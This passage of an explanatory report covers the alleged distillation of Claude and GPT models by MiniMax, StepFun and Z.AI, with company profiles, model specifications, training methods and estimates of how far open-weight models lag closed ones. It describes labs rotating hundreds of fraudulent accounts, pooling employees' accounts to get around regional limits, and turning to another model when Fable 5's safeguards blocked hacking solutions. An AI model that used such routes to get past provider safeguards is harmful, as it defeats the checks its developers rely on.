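Anthropic watched the campaign as it happened, so it had good evidence of what MiniMax was collecting and when, but it could not observe MiniMax's training. MiniMax's reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 69.4% for M2 to 74.0% for M2.1 and 80.2% for M2.5. Claude's replies may have contributed, but MiniMax was expanding its own coding tasks and reinforcement learning over the same months, and either could have produced such gains.

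Anthropic could test whether MiniMax trained on the replies it collected, because Anthropic has those replies and anyone can download the M2 models. It could compare a model's loss on the collected replies with its loss on similar replies that MiniMax never received. A clearly lower loss on the collected replies would be strong evidence that MiniMax trained on them, though it would not show how much they helped. Anthropic has published no such comparison.

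### The reseller

Anthropic named MiniMax again in its September 2026 report, in a short passage on the trade in saved conversations. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to collect customers' exchanges for training. This time Anthropic gives no count of exchanges, and it does not name the shell company.

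The conclusion is partly guesswork. Anthropic considers it significant that the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, but people in China can buy those directly and don't need a grey-market reseller. Leaving out its own models would also help MiniMax hide the connection. Still, a listed company with over a billion dollars would take a considerable legal risk by secretly reselling Claude, and training data is a more convincing motive than the profit on each request.

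If the service was already running in 2025, some of the 13 million exchanges in the February figure may have been customers' ordinary work. Those exchanges could still have been useful, since real requests are good training prompts, but MiniMax would not have designed them to copy a particular skill.

### What MiniMax has told investors

Like the other five companies, MiniMax did not immediately comment on the advisory. An Bo, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Global Times that calling distillation the "core" of the companies' work did not fit the public evidence, whether or not they had used American models. He pointed to designs that got more out of fewer chips. MiniMax's attention experiments support his point, but they concern the base model. By the company's own description, teacher models played a central role in training M2 to do office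 work and web research.

As a listed company, MiniMax also has to tell shareholders about serious risks. It did not mention Anthropic's accusation in the business review or financial discussion of its results for the first half of 2026, although Anthropic made the accusation during that period. MiniMax attributed its growth to better models, more API customers and wider use abroad. It also reported that, as of 30 June, it had no material contingent liabilities, which are possible future costs such as damages from a lawsuit. This does not amount to a denial of copying, since Anthropic had accused MiniMax publicly but had not sued it, and the advisory was still ten weeks away.

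## StepFun

Of the six companies, StepFun is the least known outside China. Jiang Daxin, formerly a chief scientist at Microsoft in Asia, founded it in Shanghai in 2023. His co-founders Zhu Yibo and Jiao Binxing had also worked at Microsoft. Zhu leads StepFun's work on computing systems, and Jiao is responsible for its data. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the facial-recognition company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026.

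StepFun's backers include Tencent and a municipal investment company owned by the city of Shanghai, which helped it raise hundreds of millions of dollars in December 2024. China AI Map's *StepFun (阶跃星辰)*, an online profile that relies on press and brokers' reports, puts its disclosed funding at more than $3.2 billion and its revenue at about 500 million yuan ($69 million), a little less than MiniMax's 2025 revenue. In February 2026 the press reported that StepFun wanted to list in Hong Kong, and the profile gives its target valuation as $10 billion. The company was still private in September.

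StepFun first tried to attract consumers with a chatbot, Yuewen, and a role-playing app, Maopaoya ("bubbling duck"), both presented in March 2024. According to DoNews, neither drew much attention. The company was stronger in speech, images and video. In February 2025 StepFun and the carmaker Geely released Step-Audio, which understands and produces speech, and Step-Video-T2V, which makes videos from written descriptions.

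In July 2026 StepFun introduced Step Edge, four models that run on phones and in cars. IT之家's *阶跃星辰发布Step Edge端侧模型全家桶，瞄准手机等终端AI应用* (2026) reports that the models can carry out simple commands on the device in as little as 0.1 seconds and send harder tasks to a larger model in the cloud. A month later, TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026) reported that the company was reorganising around foundation models and devices. The American allegations concern only the foundation models.

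### The Step models

| Model | Released | Parameters, total | Parameters, active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-2 | July 2024 | About 1 trillion | Not published | Closed |
| Step-3 | July 2025 | 321 billion | 38 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 196 billion | 11 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | May 2026 | 198 billion | 11 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
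| Step 4 | No known release | Not published | Not published | None available |
| Step 5 Preview | 20 September 2026 | 600 billion | 27 billion | Open since 15 October |

The Flash models brought StepFun back to attention after its consumer apps failed. They are small for their abilities and very fast. *Step 3.5 Flash*, an NVIDIA document, gives a typical speed of 100 to 300 tokens a second. StepFun reported that the model scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, about the same as MiniMax's M2.1. Step 3.7 Flash can also read images.

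StepFun announced Step 5 Preview 12 days after the advisory. StepFun says in *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026) that the model costs an eighth as much per task as Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview*, an independent evaluation, gave it 44 points on a general index and listed its price as $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. The model used 160 million output tokens in the evaluation, compared with a median of 90 million, so its low price per token overstates the saving.

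StepFun released the finished Step 5 on 1 December, after the period covered here. It scored 40, but on a later version of the index. In *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs*, Faisal (2026) gives the September preview a score of 29 on that version and notes that StepFun had not yet released Step 5's weights.

### Making a model cheap to run

Step-3 shows what StepFun's engineers are best at, which is designing a model to suit the chip it runs on. For each new token in a reply, the chip has to read stored data from memory and do arithmetic with it. The slower of these two steps limits how fast the model can write. A chip with fast memory and weak processors therefore needs a different model design from one with slow memory and powerful processors.

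*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), StepFun's paper on the model, starts with attention, which runs in parallel units called heads. Each head compares a query, made from the current token, with a key stored for each earlier token. The result determines how much of the earlier token's stored value the head uses. Step-3's 64 heads share one key and one value per token, each made of 256 numbers, so the model stores 512 numbers per token in each layer instead of the 32,768 it would need if each head had its own key and value.

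Sharing one key would normally limit how much the heads can differ from each other, so StepFun gives them large queries. The query for head $h$ is

$$q_h = x\,D\,U_h$$

Here $x$ is the current token's vector of 7,168 numbers, $D$ compresses it to 2,048 numbers, and $U_h$ expands those to the 256 numbers in head $h$'s query. All 64 heads use the same $D$. Computing the queries in two steps takes about 48 million weights per layer, while computing them directly would take 117 million.

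DeepSeek's V3 stores about as little, 576 numbers per token in each layer, but does more than four times as much arithmetic with them. The effect depends on the chip. At the rated speeds of two Nvidia chips made for China, and with each stored number taking up one byte, one layer needs the following time for each earlier token:

| | Reading, H800 | Arithmetic, H800 | Reading, H20 | Arithmetic, H20 |
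|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 ns | 0.14 ns | 0.14 ns | 0.94 ns |
| Step-3 | 0.15 ns | 0.03 ns | 0.13 ns | 0.22 ns |

On the H800, both models spend longer reading from memory than doing arithmetic, and their attention takes almost the same time. The H20 has slightly faster memory but less than a sixth of the H800's computing power, because Nvidia designed it to comply with stricter export rules. On the H20, arithmetic therefore takes longer than reading, and Step-3's attention is more than four times as fast as V3's. In a 100,000-token conversation, attention over all 61 layers would take about 1.4 milliseconds per new token with Step-3 and 5.7 with V3.

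The other large cost is running the experts. A chip can read an expert's weights once and apply them to many users' tokens together. An H800 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each one-byte weight needs two operations per token, so an expert should receive about 295 tokens at once to keep the chip busy. Step-3's router sends each token to 3 of 48 experts, so about 4,700 tokens must be processed at once. V3 uses 8 of 256 and would need about 9,500. StepFun argues that V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may spread their tokens over too many experts to reach their theoretical costs.

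Large batches help the experts but not attention, because the chip has to read each user's conversation separately. Long conversations also fill the memory that a larger batch would need. StepFun therefore runs attention on one group of chips and the experts on another. At every layer, the attention chips send each token's vector to the expert chips and get a result back. An operator can add attention chips when conversations get longer, or use a different type of chip for each job.

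Sending the vectors takes time, so the software divides the users' tokens into three batches. While one batch is in attention, another is with the experts and the third is being sent between the two. To give every user a new token every 50 milliseconds, the system must complete each of the three stages in about 0.27 milliseconds per layer. StepFun reports that the system produced up to 4,039 tokens a second per Nvidia chip with conversations of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek V3 under the same conditions. StepFun made this measurement itself, but the arithmetic above makes such an advantage believable.

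StepFun reduced computation differently in Step 3.5 Flash, where three of every four attention layers read only the most recent part of the text. MiniMax had rejected this method for M2 because it did badly on long texts. Step 3.5 Flash also drafts several tokens ahead and keeps the ones that pass a check.

None of this could have come from Claude's or GPT's replies, which do not reveal how a provider divides work between chips. Some of it came from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. StepFun says in its paper that DeepSeek's published work inspired its expert design, and Step-3 has the same number of layers and the same vector length as DeepSeek's V3. Cheap generation also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task.

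### The missing Step 4

In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI say that StepFun used the copied data to improve the coding and agentic functions of "its Step 4 model". StepFun does not appear to have released a model with that name. In October 2026, StepFun's *Step-5-Preview* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed collections for Step-3, Step 3.5 Flash, Step 3.7 Flash and Step 5 Preview, but none for Step 4. A closed model might not appear there, but LLM Reference's *Step Models by StepFun*, a catalogue that also covers closed models, does not mention Step 4 in its description of the family either.

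Step 4 may have been an internal name. The Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and some companies skip the number in product names, so StepFun could have developed the model as Step 4 and released it as Step 5 Preview. It could also have abandoned the project. In either case, the agencies probably had information from inside the company or from someone who worked with it. An analyst relying on public sources would more likely have named Step 3.5 Flash, which came out during the period in question.

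The name could also be a mistake, like the misprints in the lists for other companies. Outsiders cannot tell, and because they cannot identify Step 4, they cannot test it for traces of Claude or compare its abilities with those of earlier Step models.

### What StepFun allegedly took

The agencies date the copying to between late 2025 and early 2026 and name nine source models:

- from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5
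- from OpenAI, the Mini and Pro versions of GPT-5, both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 Codex, and GPT-5.2.

All nine models on this list came out between August and mid-December 2025, so it has none of the date problems in the entries for DeepSeek and MiniMax. It also fits the alleged purpose better than Moonshot AI's list, because every model on it was good at coding or agentic work and GPT-5.1 Codex was made for programming. The newest is GPT-5.2, released on 11 December. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, is missing, which suggests that the agencies' information about StepFun ends around January.

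StepFun could therefore have used the data to fine-tune Step 3.5 Flash, which it released in early February. Fine-tuning happens late enough in a model's development for replies collected in November or December to have been useful. The agencies do not claim that StepFun did this, and it may have been saving the data for a larger model.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies single out StepFun, alleging that it organised its access around pools of employees' accounts and spread the work across them to get around regional and subscription limits. That would imply that the company, or at least one of its teams, arranged the access centrally.

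Pooled accounts are weaker evidence of distillation. A software company might also buy a limited number of subscriptions and share them among programmers who wanted to use Claude or Codex every day. That would break the providers' rules without being distillation, like MiniMax's use of Claude Code for programming. To show that StepFun was training on the replies, the agencies would need evidence that it saved them in bulk or sent prompts designed to produce training examples. They have published no such evidence.

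### What outsiders can check

The public accusations earlier in 2026 named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and later Alibaba, but not StepFun. Anthropic's September report also omitted StepFun, which is the only one of the six whose traffic no American developer has publicly described. OpenAI or a cloud provider may have supplied the agencies' information.

Nobody has published a figure for StepFun alone. The agencies give only a total of "billions of tokens" for all six companies. For DeepSeek or MiniMax, readers can compare the number of exchanges with the size of a fine-tuning set and judge whether the exchanges could have made a difference. They can't do this for StepFun, because the public record is equally compatible with a few thousand coding sessions and with several billion tokens of training data.

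StepFun has published a dataset on Hugging Face called Step-3.5-Flash-SFT, and its name indicates that it contains fine-tuning examples for the February model. The other companies generally keep such data private. Anthropic and OpenAI could search the dataset for replies that their own models wrote in late 2025. Many exact matches would be far better evidence than anything in the advisory, though some could have come from public web pages or purchased datasets. Neither company has published such a search.

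Finding no matches would not clear StepFun, because the company could have removed or rewritten replies from American models before releasing the data, and the dataset may be incomplete. One user asked on the dataset's page which stage of training StepFun had used it for. The data also relates to Step 3.5 Flash, while the accusation is about Step 4.

StepFun had access to Claude by September 2026, because it published comparisons with Claude Opus 5 on long tasks. In one, each model had up to 24 hours to speed up an attention program on an Nvidia H100 chip. StepFun says that Step 5 Preview reached 508 trillion operations a second and Opus 5 493 trillion. In another, each model prepared training data to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics, and each raised its score from 53.3% to 60%. Records of these tests could also serve as training material, as with Moonshot AI's tests of Fable 5, but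 StepFun ran the tests months after the alleged campaign.

StepFun is not known to have replied publicly to the charge, and the Chinese ministries' general denials did not address its case separately. It may have to discuss the matter if it goes ahead with its Hong Kong listing, because the prospectus must describe material risks and American sanctions would be one.

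## Z.AI

Z.AI came out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two professors there, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded it in 2019, according to Caproasia. Zhang Peng is its chief executive and Liu Debing its chairman. Its Chinese name is still Zhipu. It went public as Knowledge Atlas Technology and became Z.AI Co., Ltd. in the summer of 2026.

Before its listing, the company raised more than 8.3 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in eight rounds. The private backers included Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco. In 2025 investment companies belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also invested, and in July two state-owned investors from Shanghai added 1 billion yuan. None of these investors controls the company. The founders and executives, who vote together, held about a third of the shares before the listing.

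Public bodies were also early customers. Z.AI used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, which suits governments and banks that will not send data elsewhere. One city's transport authority used its models to monitor bus traffic and predict arrival times. According to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*, the US Commerce Department added Z.AI to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025, alleging that the company worked with China's military. Z.AI said the decision had no basis in fact.

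The figures below come from the company's filings. The adjusted loss leaves out share awards to staff and the same accounting effect that inflated MiniMax's losses.

| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Loss | Adjusted loss | Share of revenue from customers' own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 144 | 97 | 95.5% |
| 2023 | 125 | 788 | 621 | 90.4% |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,958 | 2,466 | 84.5% |
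| First half of 2025 | 191 | 2,358 | 1,752 | 84.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,072 | 1,964 | 13.5% |

Z.AI's revenue from its API and related online services grew from 29 million yuan to 825 million yuan in a year, mostly because programmers began to use GLM models as coding agents. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement* of August 2026 reports total revenue of about $142 million for the half-year, a little more than MiniMax's. Z.AI spent more than twice its total revenue on research and development.

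Z.AI listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives the offer price as HK$116.20 a share, which valued the company at $6.7 billion. Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* calls the company the first large language model developer in the world to go public. In July, Z.AI sold 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising about $4 billion. This was seven times as much as the original offering raised, from roughly half as many shares.

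### The GLM models

GLM stands for General Language Model. The first version, from 2021, learned by filling in gaps in text, while recent versions predict the next token, like other language models.

| Model | Released | Parameters, total | Parameters, active per token | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | Reasoning, coding and tool use in one model |
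| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 106 billion | 12 billion | A smaller version |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | Stronger coding |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | Longer coding tasks |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | DeepSeek's sparse attention |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Longer agentic tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Probably as GLM-5 | Probably as GLM-5 | A million tokens at once |
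| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Same as GLM-5.2 | Same as GLM-5.2 | One more month of training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 320 billion | 18 billion | New design, very low price |

Z.AI released the weights of its models up to GLM-5.1 under the MIT License, and ChainCatcher's *Hong Kong stocks briefly surged over 45%* reported that it planned to do the same for GLM-5.2. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Particle News' *Zhipu releases open-source GLM-5 as OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling US models*. When Z.AI launched GLM-5, it said the model came close to Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tests and beat Gemini 3 Pro on some of them (Invezz's *China AI stocks surge as new models launch* (2026)).

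Z.AI's models have become more expensive. GLM-4.5 cost $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.20 per million output tokens, while GLM-5 cost $1.00 and $3.20. Z.AI says its average API price doubled between January and late August 2026 while usage grew fortyfold. A subscription for programmers is still cheap, at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans according to Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI says it is the better model.

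With GLM-5.2, Z.AI changed its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each task many times and compares the results, which is wasteful when one attempt takes hours. Z.AI instead uses a critic, a second network that predicts at each point how well the attempt will end. In the standard form of the technique, the advantage of step $t$ is

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

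where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before the step, $V(s_{t+1})$ its prediction afterwards, and $r_t$ any reward received on the way. If the critic gives a programming job a 40% chance of success before the model edits a file and 70% afterwards, the edit has an advantage of 0.3. The training program can therefore learn from a single attempt, and it can tell the useful steps in that attempt from the useless ones.

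### GLM-5.2 in June 2026

GLM-5.2 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on Code Arena, where users vote on programs written by competing models. On long coding tasks, GLM-5.2 came within one point of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Yellow's *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5*. Tang Jie said that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would arrive sooner than Elon Musk had forecast. In July, Goldman Sachs analysts wrote that Chinese AI was moving from the "DeepSeek moment" to the "Zhipu moment", according to Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026).

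Earlier Chinese successes had mostly been about price, so observers took this result as a sign that the gap was narrowing. An open-weight model was now comparable to the best closed ones at programming, the work customers pay most for. The result covers only coding, though, which suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check whether a program works.

The stock market's reaction is poor evidence of the model's quality. Z.AI's shares rose 32.8% on 15 June, but Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) notes that the launch coincided with Washington's order to suspend top American models overseas. Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 three days earlier. For the rest of June, GLM-5.2 was apparently the highest-ranked publicly available model on Code Arena.

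### Which models Z.AI trained on Huawei chips

Press articles often describe Z.AI as the company that trains its models on Huawei chips. The clearest case is GLM-Image, a fairly small image generator released in January 2026. Z.AI said it did all of the training on Huawei's Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's training software. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, roughly 2% as many as GLM-5. More than half of them began as an existing GLM language model, and Z.AI's claim doesn't necessarily cover that model's original training.

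The main difficulty with new chips is keeping them busy. Z.AI's own training software for the Ascend servers did this in three ways. It queued instructions in advance, so that a chip did not have to wait for the next one. It let chips exchange results while they were still calculating. It also merged several small operations into one, so that the chips accessed memory less often.

Z.AI's announcement named Huawei's Ascend and several other Chinese chips as hardware for running GLM-5, which is much easier than training it. Many websites went further and claimed that the company had trained the model entirely on Huawei chips. Z.AI's interim results describe a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips for answering customers' requests, but they name no chip used for training. If Z.AI had trained a leading model without American hardware, it would have had a strong reason to tell its shareholders.

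Z.AI also rents most of its computing. At the end of June it owed suppliers 1.4 billion yuan for computing services, while all its own property and equipment was worth 0.9 billion. The Entity List makes it hard for Z.AI to buy American chips, but renting computing time does not require buying them. Z.AI may therefore have trained GLM-5 and its successors on Nvidia chips in somebody else's data centre, on Huawei chips, or on a mixture.

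Running the models on Chinese chips has been an achievement. The chips have too little memory, and it is slow, which makes texts of a million tokens especially hard to process. Z.AI wrote software that recalculates some results to avoid storing and moving them. It also used separate groups of chips to process images, read the prompt and write the reply. The company says these changes tripled performance on the same hardware, and that for coding the cost per token is now comparable to that of imported chips. The engineers used GLM-5.3 to help write the code.

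Even so, Z.AI was short of computing power for much of the year. In February it appealed for help, on the same day that Anthropic accused three of Z.AI's Chinese competitors of distillation (Yicai's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*). A company in that position has a motive to do less reinforcement learning by first training on another model's answers.

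### What Z.AI allegedly took

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. According to CyberInsider, the agencies say Z.AI had done this by mid-2026. Of the six companies, Z.AI is accused of copying the fewest models and the most recent ones.

Anthropic says Z.AI was responsible for over 3.4 million exchanges during 17 days in June and July 2026. Most took place within ten days in June, when Z.AI allegedly rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect Opus 4.8's reasoning. Each account would have averaged about 1,100 exchanges a day over those ten days.

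Z.AI allegedly used most of those requests to send previously captured reasoning back to Claude, which tidied it into a form suitable for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through this cleaning system. It also says Z.AI had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

These jobs match Z.AI's description of how it builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, though any developer would need the same jobs done. In its interim results, the company describes "research agents" that turn real engineering work into exercises, "judge agents" that try them out, and automatic checks that decide whether a solution earns a reward. It does not say which models do this work. They may all be GLM models, as the company implies when it speaks of each generation training the next, but if Anthropic is right, Claude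 did some of the work.

Z.AI allegedly ran a second campaign, focused on hacking, shortly before GLM-5.3. Its researchers used public records of software flaws to make puzzles in which a model has to break into a system. They first tried to get solutions from Fable 5, but its safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic does not name the other company, but it may have been OpenAI, since the agencies list GPT-5.5.

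Z.AI now advertises cybersecurity as its next business after coding. It reports that one of its models scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison may overstate Z.AI's lead, because a model with strong safeguards can lose points by refusing tasks. The company also says its models had found 2,436 flaws in real software by the end of June, including 1,097 of medium or high severity.

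### The dates point to GLM-5.3

| Date, 2026 | Z.AI | American models |
|---|---|---|
| February | GLM-5 | |
| Early April | GLM-5.1 | |
| Late April | | GPT-5.5 |
| Late May | | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| By 15 June | GLM-5.2 | |
| June and July | 17 days of traffic counted by Anthropic | |
| August | GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash | |

GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 came out before both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so they can't have learned from either model. It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 could have. Before its release, Z.AI had about seven weeks to use GPT-5.5's replies, which is enough for fine-tuning, but less than three weeks to use Opus 4.8's.

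The traffic Anthropic counted probably came too late to help train GLM-5.2. If the 17 days were consecutive and reached into July, they began on 15 June at the earliest, and Z.AI had launched GLM-5.2 by then. Some of the traffic could have come earlier in June only if Anthropic added up separate periods, and even then Z.AI would have had only days to train GLM-5.2 on it.

GLM-5.2 therefore nearly matched Opus 4.8 on long coding tasks before it could have learned much from that model. Older Claude models might have helped, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have publicly accused Z.AI of using them for GLM-5.2. The only older model Anthropic names is Opus 4.6, which Z.AI allegedly used in the hacking campaign before GLM-5.3. The published charge therefore explains less about the success that made Z.AI famous in June than about any other part of its record.

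GLM-5.3 fits the charge well. Z.AI says it made the model by training GLM-5.2 for one more month, without changing its design or size. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that month would have fallen mostly in July or early August, just after the traffic. The company says GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks from start to finish than GLM-5.2 in its own coding evaluation. It calls this close to a controlled experiment and says it proves that more reinforcement learning and harder tasks improve the model. The experiment is much less controlled if the extra month of training also used Opus 4.8's reasoning.

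With the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Anthropic could run the same kind of test as on MiniMax's models, and the result would be clearer because GLM-5.2 would serve as a baseline. If GLM-5.3 were much better than GLM-5.2 at predicting the replies Z.AI allegedly collected, but not at predicting similar replies, the most likely reason would be that it had trained on the collected ones. Nobody has published such a test.

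### Whether "billions of tokens" fits

The agencies' figure for Z.AI is plausible, although this depends on which exchanges count as copying. The table uses two lengths, 500 tokens (a short reply) and 5,355 tokens (the average training example for DeepSeek's R1). The middle row assumes that just over half of the 3 million exchanges in the ten June days were cleaning, the smallest share that fits Anthropic's description of "most".

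| Exchanges | At 500 tokens | At 5,355 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 770,609 that passed through the cleaning system | 0.4 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1.9 million, the most that could be fresh requests | 1.0 billion | 10.2 billion |
| 3.4 million, all of them | 1.7 billion | 18.2 billion |

Reasoning is usually long, so the right-hand column is more realistic for this campaign. If each exchange in the first row yielded one cleaned piece of reasoning, Z.AI would have had 4.1 billion tokens from Opus 4.8 alone, almost exactly the size of R1's whole fine-tuning set. The 18.2 billion figure overestimates the training data because it counts much of the same reasoning more than once. No public count exists for GPT-5.5.

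"Billions" is therefore a fair description. That many tokens could matter in fine-tuning, but they would be a tiny fraction of the 28.5 trillion used to train GLM-5. At $25 per million output tokens, the list price of earlier Opus models, even 18.2 billion tokens would have cost only about $455,000, compared with the $317 million that Z.AI spent on research and development in the first half of the year.

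### What shareholders have heard

Z.AI is not known to have answered the agencies or Anthropic. It did not mention distilling American models in its interim results, published on 31 August, eight days before the advisory, but no American developer had publicly accused it by then. It reported no significant contingent liabilities. It listed failing to protect its own intellectual property as a risk, but not claims that it had taken someone else's.

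Z.AI tells shareholders that it is moving from supervised fine-tuning towards a method it abbreviates as OPD. Researchers normally use OPD to mean on-policy distillation, the method Alibaba used on its small Qwen3 model, and Claude could not be the teacher for that method. But Z.AI's glossary defines OPD as "Offline Policy Distillation", which would suggest training on a teacher's stored replies. This may be a translation error, and the teacher may well be another GLM model.

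RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026) reported in June that Z.AI planned to list in Shanghai as well. If it does, it will have to disclose more. Investors in the July share sale, who agreed on 9 July to pay HK$1,588 a share, had no such warning. If Anthropic's 17 days were consecutive, the traffic it counted had ended only days before that agreement.

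## How the six stand in open-weight AI

The six companies rank differently depending on the measure. In September 2026, Moonshot AI and Z.AI had the strongest open-weight models. Developers had built more new models on Alibaba's Qwen than on any other family, and DeepSeek had recently taken first place for requests on the routing service OpenRouter. MiniMax and StepFun did not lead on any of these measures.

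### Capability scores

A capability index combines a model's results on several tests into one number. The press often quotes the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index is useful for comparing models released within a few months of each other, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

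On 18 August, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60, the same as Kimi K3 (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much.

| Company | Model | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 60 on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis |
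| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | 60 on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 44 on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 800 on a scale where GPT-5.5 has 1,260 | US government |
| MiniMax | M3 | 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro | MiniMax |

The last two results come from other tests, so they cannot be ranked against the first three. Alibaba is harder to place among open-weight developers because it stopped releasing the weights of its large models in April, starting with Qwen3.6.

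The gap between Chinese and American models also varies widely by task, which a single total doesn't show. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%. Mozilla notes that the companies themselves ran most of the tests in its comparison of K3 with closed models.

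### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a second index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open model, it counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

By this method K3 was 95 days behind at release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. For the last 12 of those 64 days, Moonshot AI was already selling K3.1 Pro through its API but had not released the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

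Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 177 days (about six months) behind closed models. Even so, it must have scored higher than K3, because a closed model matched K3's score in April but none reached Ergo's 323 points until Fable 5 in June.

A model that is only a few months behind the leaders can still score many points lower if the leaders are improving quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it went on sale in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

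From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the research group Epoch AI's own index of general ability. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity alone, its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. A developer can catch up on average by improving its models at mathematics and ordinary programming, even if they stay further behind at breaking into computers. K3.1 Pro would not necessarily have shortened the cybersecurity lag, because Moonshot AI removed hacking data from it before releasing the weights.

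The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the field. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions or similar tasks, and the answers can also end up in the web pages used for pretraining. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) included private tests when it evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and estimated a lag of about eight months. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

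| Estimate | Models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
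| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields, some private tests | 8 months |

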